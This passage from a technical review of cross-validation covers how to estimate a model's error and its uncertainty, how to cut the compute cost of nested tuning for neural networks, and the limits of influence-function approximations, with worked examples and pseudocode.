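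The team can't reliably estimate these covariances from its own results. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that, as Eve and colleagues put it, no estimate of this variance from a single run of k-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every data distribution. The problem appears even with estimates that are weighted sums of products of two errors. If μ is the true average error, the product of the errors on examples i and j has an expected value of μ² plus their covariance. The weights must add up to 1 to reproduce the formula above, so the estimate is too high by μ² on average. Subtracting the square of the measured average doesn't help, because that square exceeds μ² on average by exactly the variance the team is trying to estimate.

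### A rough correction

Nadeau and Bengio's approximation offers a way to widen the error bars. Suppose the fold scores have variance V and correlation ρ. The observed variance between folds, s², is on average only V(1 − ρ), because a shared error moves all the scores together and doesn't spread them apart. The variance of the average is V(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K). Dividing the second expression by the first gives

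$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)\approx s^2\left(\frac{1}{K}+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right).$$

If ρ equals the test fraction, the last term is the size of the test set divided by the size of the training set:

$$\mathrm{SE}=s\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}.$$

In the NACHOS trials on chest X-rays, the average accuracy was 0.75 and the standard deviation between the four folds was 0.06. The usual standard error is 0.06/√4 = 0.03. If the folds are about equal in size, the corrected one is

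$$0.06\sqrt{\tfrac14+\tfrac13}\approx 0.046.$$

With only four folds, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. The correction therefore widens the interval from about 0.65–0.85 to 0.60–0.90. For the ten kidneys, with a standard deviation of 0.09, the standard error rises from 0.028 to 0.041.

These figures are only a heuristic. The approximation was meant for repeated random splits whose test sets can overlap, whereas the X-ray folds were four separate collections from different hospitals. Nobody knows the true correlation between their scores, so the corrected standard error could still be too small, or too large.

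The correction tends to be overcautious when researchers use it to compare two methods. Eve and colleagues applied a t-test with this correction to pairs of networks on the cancer images. When they compared each network with itself on different splits, the test wrongly found a difference less than 3% of the time on average. But it also missed most real differences. With 640 images for training and validation, averages over 20 splits ranked WideResNet101 below each of the other two networks in all 50 study sets. The test confirmed the difference in only 32% of them for DenseNet121 and 26% for MobileNetV2. A researcher with one small dataset can therefore often rank two methods correctly but fail to confirm the difference. Running more splits can't solve this, because the term n_test/n_train stays at 0.25.

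### Intervals for the error of a fitted model

Bates and colleagues found a similar problem with intervals calculated from the errors on individual examples as if those errors were independent. They fitted a penalised logistic regression, a simple classifier, to simulated datasets with 90 examples and 1,000 features, only four of which were predictive. Intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended rate. In other difficult cases, such intervals missed the true error two to three times as often as intended.

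It also matters whether the interval is meant to cover the error of the pipeline or of the fitted model. Bates and colleagues found that cross-validation estimates pipeline error better than model error, which has a simple explanation in linear regression. For a given set of inputs and normally distributed noise, the fitted coefficients are statistically independent of the residuals (the differences between the model's predictions and the data). The model's true error depends only on the coefficients, and the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, so the estimate contains no information about whether this particular model turned out better or worse than usual.

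To get wider and more accurate intervals, Bates and colleagues developed their own form of nested cross-validation, the one without tuning. It estimates how far a cross-validated error typically is from the true error of the fitted model:

```
interval(data, K, repetitions):
    for each repetition:
        divide data into K folds
        for each fold j:
            inner = error from (K - 1)-fold cross-validation without fold j
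            model = fit on all the data except fold j
            outer = error of model on fold j
            record inner
            record gap   = (inner - outer)^2
            record noise = variance of the errors on fold j / size of fold j
    mse = average gap - average noise
    return average inner error ± 1.96 × sqrt(mse)
```

The inner estimate and the outer score both estimate the true error of the same model. The outer score is right on average and uses examples that had no part in the inner estimate, so the average squared gap between them equals the inner estimate's squared error plus the variance of the outer score. The procedure can estimate this variance and subtract it. For example, with an error rate of 15% and 200 examples in each fold, the variance is about 6.4 squared percentage points. If the average squared gap is 9, the remainder is 2.6, so the cross-validated error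 is typically off by about 1.6 percentage points. The full procedure also makes small corrections because its models train on less than the whole dataset.

One division into five folds takes 15 fits, five that each leave out one fold and ten that each leave out a pair. Each pair needs only one fit because the same fit is used whichever of the two folds the outer loop leaves out. Repeating this 200 times gives Cao and Stringer's figure of 3,000 fits, which would take about two days at a minute per fit or four months at an hour. Evaluating a whole pipeline that tunes over 50 configurations on one validation set would take 51 fits in place of each one, for a total of 153,000.

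Sun and Tibshirani (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for the Cox Model Test Error from Cross-Validation*, extended the procedure to the Cox model, a standard model for predicting survival times. In simulations, its intervals missed the test error at about the intended rate, whereas those from ordinary cross-validation did not, especially when there were more features than patients. These simulations, like the original experiments, used models that take very little time to fit.

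Cao and Stringer found a way to calculate the interval from a single fit for penalised regression with squared error. In these models, every prediction is a weighted sum of the observed outcomes. Write ŷ = Hy, where y is the list of outcomes, ŷ the predictions, and H a matrix that depends only on the inputs and the penalty. If I is a set of examples to leave out, the errors that a model fitted without them would make are

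$$\big(\mathbf{1}-H_{II}\big)^{-1}\big(y_I-\hat y_I\big),$$

where **1** is the identity matrix and H_II is the part of H for those examples. For a single example with a residual of 2 and a diagonal entry of 0.2 in H, the error without it would be 2/(1 − 0.2) = 2.5. The same formula gives the result of leaving out any fold or pair of folds, so there is no need to refit the model.

This shortcut doesn't work for neural networks, because their predictions aren't a fixed weighted sum of the training outcomes, and changing the training data can lead to quite different weights. A team that wants this kind of interval for a deep network would have to run all the fits.

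### Which estimate each user needs

A farm that installs one frozen network needs to know that network's model error. It should test its copy on new photographs from its own fields, and it doesn't need to retrain anything.

Comparing two training methods requires estimating the difference between their pipeline errors. With one dataset, the best available estimate is the average difference over splits shared by both methods, with a corrected standard error. Using separately collected datasets is better still.

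Suppose the leaf team plans to collect new photographs and train a new network every season, and wants to predict how well the next network will perform. The cross-validated average is a reasonable forecast if the new photographs resemble the old ones, but the margin of error has to include the variation between networks. If the average has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points and individual networks vary around it with a standard deviation of 1 point, the combined standard deviation is √(0.5² + 1²) = 1.1 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 2.2 points. More splits would reduce only the standard error of the average. Once the new network is trained, the team can get a better estimate by testing it on some of the new season's photographs before the farm installs it.

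## Ways to cut the cost of repeated evaluation

The total compute for nested cross-validation is roughly the number of outer folds, times the number of inner folds, times the number of configurations, times the compute for one fit. Adding processors shortens the wait but doesn't change the total, so a team that wants to use less compute has to reduce one of these four factors. Researchers have found ways to reduce each one, but they have tested most of these methods on models that take seconds to fit, and every method leaves some error in the performance estimate.

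### Correcting the winning score afterwards

Flat cross-validation takes 251 fits, and the main problem with its score is that choosing the best-scoring configuration makes it optimistic. Tsamardinos and colleagues' bootstrap bias-corrected cross-validation estimates this optimism from predictions that the flat procedure has already made, so it needs no outer loop.

In flat cross-validation, every configuration predicts every photograph once, using a network that didn't train on that photograph. The team saves these predictions in a table with a row for each photograph and a column for each configuration, and then resamples the rows:

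```
corrected(predictions, labels, B):
    repeat B times:
        sample   = n rows drawn at random, with replacement
        left_out = the rows that did not come up
        winner   = the configuration with the best score on sample
        record the winner's score on left_out
    return average of the B recorded scores
```

Bootstrap bias-corrected cross-validation repeats the choice of configuration but not the training. Each round samples rows with replacement from the saved out-of-fold predictions, picks the configuration that performs best on them, and records its score on the rows that weren't drawn, which are about 37% of the total on average. Because those rows didn't influence the choice, the luck that made a configuration win doesn't carry over to its recorded score. Tsamardinos and colleagues used 1,000 rounds, which take very little computation compared with training.

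Take ten photographs and three configurations. Configuration A is wrong on photographs 4 and 9, B on 2, 7 and 9, and C on 1, 6 and 9. A wins with a flat score of 80%. Three rounds of resampling might go like this:

| Photographs drawn | Accuracy of A, B and C on them | Winner | Left out | Winner's accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 8, 9, 10 | 90%, 80%, 60% | A | 4, 7 | 50% |
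| 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 8, 9, 10, 10 | 70%, 90%, 70% | B | 1, 2, 7 | 33% |
| 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 9 | 70%, 50%, 60% | A | 3, 10 | 100% |

The average is 61%, a very rough figure with only ten photographs and three rounds, but the example shows the mechanism. B won the second round because two of the three photographs it got wrong happened not to come up, and those two then lowered its score on the photographs left out.

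An older correction, which Tibshirani and Tibshirani published in 2009, also needs no extra fits. Write eₖ(c) for the error of configuration c on fold k, and c* for the overall winner. The corrected error is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k(c^*) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[e_k(c^*)-\min_c e_k(c)\Big].$$

The second term is the average gap between the configuration that is best overall and the best one on each fold. The result depends heavily on the size of the folds. If the ten photographs form two folds, 1 to 5 and 6 to 10, no configuration beats A on either, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 80%. If the same predictions came from ten folds of one photograph each, the estimate would be 70%. Tsamardinos and colleagues point out that the correction can double the error, so a classifier with many classes and a 70% error rate could get an estimated error of 140%.

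The comparison covered 196 simulated settings, with 20 to 1,000 examples and 50 to 2,000 configurations. The flat score was up to 17 percentage points too high, while nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. The bootstrap correction was slightly too pessimistic, by 1.3 points more than nested cross-validation on average and by 3.4 points in the worst case, which had 20 examples. This is probably because each resample contains fewer distinct examples than the full dataset, so the configuration chosen on it is a little worse than the one chosen on all the data. The older correction was too optimistic with 20 or 40 examples and too pessimistic with more.

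The results were similar on samples of 20 to 500 examples from nine real datasets. With ten folds and 610 configurations, nested cross-validation took 61,011 fits for each sample and the corrected flat procedure took 6,101. Tsamardinos and colleagues also tried repeating the flat procedure ten times with new folds, which takes about as many fits as nesting. With 40 or more examples, the repeats led to better models than nested cross-validation on seven of the nine datasets, probably because nesting uses its extra fits only for assessment, while repeats also improve the choice of configuration.

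These experiments used random forests, support vector machines and penalised linear models, not deep networks. The correction needs only saved predictions, so a team could apply it to networks without changes. Buturović's flat cross-validation of image classifiers would have supplied those predictions. Buturović also argues that a team with few images shouldn't set aside another holdout set, because the network then has fewer images to learn from. The correction fits that advice because it needs no separate test set.

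Resampling can't correct the results if each training run keeps the weights that scored best on the held-out fold, because every saved prediction has already benefited from the labels. The same problem arises when a search uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, because resampling repeats the choice among 50 finished configurations but not the search that produced them. For a measure like AUROC, which compares scores across examples, Tsamardinos and colleagues warn that the networks from different folds must produce scores on the same scale.

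The correction also works with a single validation set. The leaf team would then need only 50 trials and a refit, and could divide all its photographs between training and validation. The estimate would be noisier because it would be based on perhaps 2,000 photographs instead of 10,000.

### Dropping weak configurations after a few folds

Most configurations do worse than the best one found so far, and the first fold is often enough to show this. Bergman, Purucker and Hutter (2024), in *Don't Waste Your Time*, tested two simple rules for stopping cross-validation early. Both compare a new configuration's average score over the folds completed so far with the results of the current best configuration. The aggressive rule drops the new configuration if its average is no better than the current best's average, while the forgiving rule drops it only if its average is no better than the current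 best's worst single fold.

Suppose the leading configuration scored 80%, 84%, 85%, 85% and 86% on its five folds, an average of 84%. A new configuration that scores 82% on the first fold would be dropped under the aggressive rule but would continue under the forgiving one.

In the ideal case, where the scores have no noise and the 50 configurations come in random order, the t-th configuration would beat all its predecessors with probability 1/t. The expected number of new leaders would then be 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/50, or about 4.5. Only these would need all five folds under the aggressive rule, so the flat procedure would take about 69 fits instead of 251.

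Bergman and colleagues ran one-hour random searches on 36 tabular datasets. The table gives their results for a small neural network. An early-stopping rule failed on a dataset if the search using it didn't match, within the hour, the best validation score reached without early stopping.

| Folds | Configurations tried, no early stopping | Forgiving rule | Aggressive rule | Failures, forgiving | Failures, aggressive |
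|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,823 | 6,562 | 7,928 | 6 of 36 | 21 of 36 |
| 5 | 1,460 | 3,704 | 6,383 | 1 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| 10 | 706 | 1,607 | 5,279 | 0 of 36 | 20 of 36 |

Where the forgiving rule succeeded, it reached the same validation score in a little over half the time. The aggressive rule tried far more configurations but often discarded good ones. In about 40% of cases, it dropped the best configuration from the full search after a single fold.

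The better validation scores led to better test scores for random forests but not for the neural network. Bergman and colleagues attribute this to overfitting that depends on the algorithm. The result would be expected if trying more configurations against the same folds leads to more overtuning. A team with small networks may therefore benefit more from using early stopping to finish sooner than from using it to lengthen the search.

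Tsamardinos and colleagues use a more careful rule, based on their bootstrap. After each fold, they resample the predictions made so far and drop any configuration that does worse than the best one so far in more than 99% of the resamples. With 500 examples and ten folds, this typically cut the number of fits to between a half and a fifth, with little or no loss in the quality of the final model. With 100 examples or fewer, the final model could be much worse, by 9% on one dataset. In those cases, the rule had usually dropped more than 95% of the configurations after the first couple of folds, each of which held at most ten examples. They recommend waiting for at least 50 predictions per configuration before dropping any, and the leaf team would have 2,000 after the first fold.

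Racing methods go back to the "Hoeffding races" that Maron and Moore introduced in 1994. Each race puts a confidence interval around every configuration's error and drops a configuration once its interval no longer overlaps the leader's. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of √(ln 40 / 2n) for n test examples. With 2,000 examples the margin is 3.0 percentage points, so the race drops a configuration only when it is about 6 points behind. As *Fast Cross-Validation via Sequential Testing* (2012) explains, the original races reduce the number of test examples scored, but each model still has to be fully trained first. Training takes most of the computation in deep learning, so a useful race between neural networks has to skip whole folds.

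Researchers have for some time saved computation when tuning small networks by dropping poor settings before cross-validation is complete. *Efficient, adaptive cross-validation for tuning and comparing models* (2012) describes tuning the size and weight penalty of a network on drug-screening data. The procedure dropped the worst settings after two rounds of cross-validation, and averages over 100 rounds confirmed that they were the worst. A looser significance threshold makes such a procedure faster but more likely to choose an inferior setting.

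With large networks, stopping during a training run is more natural than stopping between folds. *Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training* (2025) describes a procedure that pauses all runs at fixed points, predicts the final performance of each, and ends a fixed share of them, starting with the least promising. If the leaf team dropped half its runs a quarter of the way through training and half of the rest at the midpoint, the 50 trials would take about as much computation as 25 full ones. This risks dropping good configurations that start slowly, such as those with a low learning rate.

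None of these rules makes the winner's score more trustworthy. Eve and colleagues note that racing settles comparisons between candidates but doesn't make any one candidate's estimate more precise. A team that races its configurations still needs an outer loop, a test set or a correction to estimate how well the winner performs.

### A thinner inner loop

The inner loop is a good place to reduce computation. The team uses the inner scores only to choose a configuration, so it doesn't matter if they are optimistic.

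Baygin and colleagues say that three inner folds are often adequate for ranking configurations. Using three would reduce the leaf team's total from 1,255 fits to 5 × (3 × 50 + 1) = 755. A single validation split inside each outer fold would reduce it to 255.

Buturović's experiments, which had no outer loop, suggest that tuning on a single split reduces the network's quality only slightly with 1,000 or more images. The loss may be larger with very little data. With 300 X-rays, five-fold tuning improved the vision transformer's test AUROC by 0.021. With 100 X-rays, the estimated gain was 0.058, but the 95% interval ran from −0.021 to 0.138.

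Trying fewer configurations saves just as much computation. In an example with 1,024 configurations and ten outer folds, Baygin and colleagues calculate that a random search of 100 configurations cuts the number of fits from 51,210 to 5,010. Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next configuration, would take 3,010 fits with 60 trials. Both searches must start afresh in each outer fold.

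If the leaf team cut its search from 50 random configurations to 20, nested 5-by-5 cross-validation would take 505 fits. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.25 for the best of 50. If the true accuracy of the configurations has a standard deviation of one point, the shorter search lowers the accuracy of the chosen configuration by at most about 0.4 points on average. But the team must also use the shorter search for the final network, or the nested score will estimate the performance of a different pipeline.

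### Cheaper fits

A team can also keep all 1,255 fits and make each one faster. The usual way is to take a network that somebody else has pretrained, freeze its weights, and train only a small classifier, called a head, on its outputs. The standard ResNet-18 produces 512 numbers, called features, for each photograph just before its last layer. The leaf team would compute these features once for all 10,000 photographs and save them.

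If an ordinary fit makes 30 passes over 6,000 photographs, it processes 180,000 in total, and each takes about three times as much computation as it would without updating the weights. Extracting the features takes only one pass and no weight updates, so it uses less than 2% of the computation of one fit. Each head is then a small model with 512 inputs, and nested cross-validation might take minutes. Smith and colleagues made nesting practical in much the same way.

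Baygin and colleagues say that a team may reuse features in this way only if the extractor was fixed independently of the current labels. If the team fine-tunes the network on its own photographs, it has to repeat the fine-tuning inside every outer training set. Freezing the network also rules out many tuning choices, such as the learning rate of the whole network. To train on distorted copies of the photographs, the team has to extract features for each copy. The score measures the performance of the frozen pipeline and is a poor guide to how well a fine-tuned network would do.

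If the head is a ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, the team can skip even the repeated small fits. The exact formula that Cao and Stringer use for their error intervals also covers nested tuning. The team leaves out the outer test fold and one inner fold together to get an inner validation score, and only the outer test fold to get the outer score. For a search over 50 penalties, 50 fits and some matrix algebra give exactly the same scores as all 1,255 fits. The features must be the same in every fold, so rescaling them in a way that depends on the data would make the scores inexact.

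Some pretrained models for tabular data, called tabular foundation models, need no training on a new dataset. They take in the labelled rows together with the new ones and predict the missing labels without changing their weights. Bin Tareaf and colleagues included two of these, TabPFN v2 and TabICL, among the ten classifiers they compared on heart-attack survey data. With the two most suspect questions removed, TabICL had the highest average AUROC of the ten over five random splits, at 0.8440, and TabPFN v2 had the lowest, at 0.8395. The researchers attribute TabPFN's small deficit to their use of eight random samples of 10,000 respondents instead of the full training set.

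TabICL and TabPFN shift computing time from training to prediction. TabICL took 3.5 seconds to read in 265,240 labelled respondents and 1,154 seconds on a graphics processor to score 88,413 new ones. TabPFN took 642 seconds. One conventional model, a type of boosted additive model, scored the same people in 0.1 seconds. Five-fold cross-validation scores every respondent once, so TabICL would take a little over an hour and a half for the whole dataset. That is reasonable for an evaluation with no tuning, but slow for a service that has to score people every day.

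A third possibility is to tune a small version of a network and use the best settings for the large one. If a trial on the small version takes a tenth of the computation, five outer folds, each with one validation split and 50 trials, take as much computation as 5 × (50 × 0.1 + 1) = 30 full-size fits, instead of 255. The outer test still gives a fair estimate of the large network's performance because it scores that network on untouched data. But the best settings for the small network may not be the best for the large one. The best learning rate often falls as networks get wider, and a set of rules called maximal update parametrisation rescales it, which is meant to let a value tuned on the small network work for the large one. Settings that limit overfitting may transfer less well, since a larger network can memorise more.

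Bergman and colleagues mention related work in which searches that rely on low-compute trials gain most over random search when those trials rank configurations in the same order as full trials. The leaf team could check this by training five of its configurations at both network sizes and comparing the rankings before using the small network for the rest.

### When pretraining has seen the test examples

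If a pretrained network's training data included some of the team's photographs, the network learned from them before the team made its first split, and cross-validation cannot remove this problem. It affects every fold, so the variation between folds does not reveal it.

The possible damage is easy to work out. Suppose the network's true accuracy is a, and it has memorised the correct answers for a share q of the test examples. Its measured accuracy will be

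$$a + q(1-a).$$

If the model's true accuracy were 80% and it had memorised a tenth of the test examples, the team would measure 82%. Adding more test examples from the same source wouldn't correct this overestimate.

Buturović's third dataset, Tiny ImageNet, is an example of the risk. Its photographs come from ImageNet, which was also used to pretrain the ResNet-18 that Buturović tested, so the network may have learned from some of the test photographs and their labels. Buturović acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show how networks learn from data independent of their pretraining. The accuracies may be too high, but the comparison between tuning protocols is still fair because they all started from the same network. The X-rays don't overlap with ImageNet, which consists of photographs of everyday objects.

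Overlap between pretraining and test data is more serious when the pretraining data included the test labels. Smith and colleagues' networks had seen many of the test samples, but without labels. TabPFN and TabICL learned from artificially generated tables, so they can't have memorised real survey respondents. For other models, the safest test data is data that didn't exist when pretraining ended, such as photographs the leaf team could take of next season's plants.

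### Estimating the effect of retraining from a single fit

The most ambitious shortcut is to fit each configuration once on all the data and then calculate how its weights would have changed if some examples had been missing. This calculation is exact for ridge regression and approximate for other models. Statisticians call the approximation the infinitesimal jackknife, and machine-learning researchers usually know it through influence functions.

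Give each of the n training examples a weight wᵢ, which is normally 1, and let ℓᵢ(θ) be the loss on example i for a model with parameters θ. (In a neural network, these parameters are what the network's own weights are.) Training finds the θ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

At the minimum θ̂, the slope of this function is zero in every direction. Let gᵢ be the gradient of ℓᵢ at θ̂, meaning its slope with respect to each parameter, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. If wᵢ changes slightly, θ̂ has to move so that the slope stays at zero, which requires

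$$\frac{1}{n}g_i + H\,\frac{d\hat\theta}{dw_i} = 0.$$

Leaving out a set of examples I means changing their weights from 1 to 0. Treating that as one small step gives

$$\hat\theta_{-I} \approx \hat\theta + \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\sum_{i\in I} g_i.$$

The team can then score these adjusted parameters on the examples in I, as if it had retrained the model without them. For 50 configurations, the team needs only 50 fits, regardless of the number of folds.

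A one-parameter model shows the weakness of the formula. Fitting a single number to the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 by minimising half the squared error gives their mean, 4. Without the 10, the best fit would be 2.5. Here H = 1 and the gradient for the value 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula gives 4 − 6/5 = 2.8. This is only 80% of the true change, because the formula assumes a small change to the data and removing a fifth of it is a large one. The predicted error on the left-out value is therefore 7.2 instead of 7.5, which is slightly optimistic.

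Leaving out one example among thousands is a much smaller change, and most of the theory is about cases like that. Giordano, Stephenson and Liu (2018), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, proved that under mild conditions the approximation becomes accurate as the dataset grows if the number of left-out examples stays fixed. They report that it runs up to about ten times as fast as refitting. The guarantee doesn't cover five-fold cross-validation, which leaves out a fifth of the data however large the dataset is. *Approximate Cross-validation* (2020) compares the method with a slower one that recalculates the Hessian for each left-out example. For suitably regular models with a penalty, the difference between the two estimates shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n². *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) handles larger groups by adding together a more accurate step for each left-out example.

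Deep networks violate the assumptions behind the formula, and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists the main problems. The formula needs a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction, but training usually stops before the network reaches a minimum, and the loss may be flat or curve downwards in some directions. The matrix H then has no inverse, or has one that gives the wrong sign in the directions that curve downwards. Adding a large enough constant to the diagonal of H corrects both problems but changes what the formula estimates.

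*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) describes influence functions as approximating a network whose loss on the chosen example has changed but whose weights and outputs stay close to the original, rather than a network trained afresh. This is a serious flaw for cross-validation, because a network that has memorised a photograph may still retain it after a small adjustment, and its score on that photograph would probably be too good.

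The size of H is another obstacle. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so the full matrix would have around 120 trillion entries. Practical methods replace H with something much smaller, which adds a further approximation.

According to *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), influence-function estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for ResNet-50 and very imprecise on ImageNet. Their accuracy also depended on the network's depth and width and on the strength of the penalty on its weights. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues regard the cause as unclear and question the procedures used to check the estimates. Their doubts about these procedures are reasonable, because the estimates are checked against retrained models, and retraining gives noisy results. Calle and colleagues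 ran one configuration twice on the same kidney scans and got results 17 points apart, a difference that no formula based on a single fit could predict.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence scores on language models in a different way. They removed all the sentences with a certain grammatical construction, or all those supporting a certain fact, and retrained to confirm that the model had learned it from them. Then they checked whether influence scores for the original model picked out the removed sentences. The top-scoring sentences were relevant on average but didn't always contain the construction or the fact. A rough ranking like this can help find where a model learned something, but cross-validation needs the size of the change in error, which is harder to estimate accurately.

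The approximation is much safer for a head on a frozen network. A logistic regression with a penalty has a single minimum, and with 512 features its Hessian is only about 512 by 512. The leaf team could use the formula for such a head and check it by refitting a few folds.

### Fits and remaining errors

The table assumes 50 configurations. Totals for methods with an outer loop exclude the final round of tuning that produces the deployed network.

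| Method | Fits for T = 50 | Main error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nested 5-by-5 | 1,255 | Chance variation between datasets and splits |
| Nested, three inner folds | 755 | Slightly less reliable choice of configuration |
| Five outer folds, one validation split in each | 255 | Less reliable choice, mainly with little data |
| Flat five-fold with bootstrap correction | 251 | Slight pessimism, and optimism from a guided search |
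| One validation set with bootstrap correction | 51 | The same, with more noise |
| Flat five-fold, dropping weak configurations | About 70 to 251 | Good configurations lost early, and an optimistic winning score |
| Tuning at a tenth of the cost, five outer folds, one validation split in each | Equivalent of 30 | Settings that don't suit the full-size network |
| Frozen network, nested 5-by-5 for the head | 1,255 very small ones | Limits of the frozen features, and possible leaks from pretraining |
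| Frozen network with a ridge head, nested exactly | 50 very small ones | The same |
| Tabular foundation model, five folds | None, but five rounds of slow prediction | Limits of a model that can't adapt its weights |
| Infinitesimal jackknife | 50 | An optimistic winning score, and large approximation errors for deep networks |
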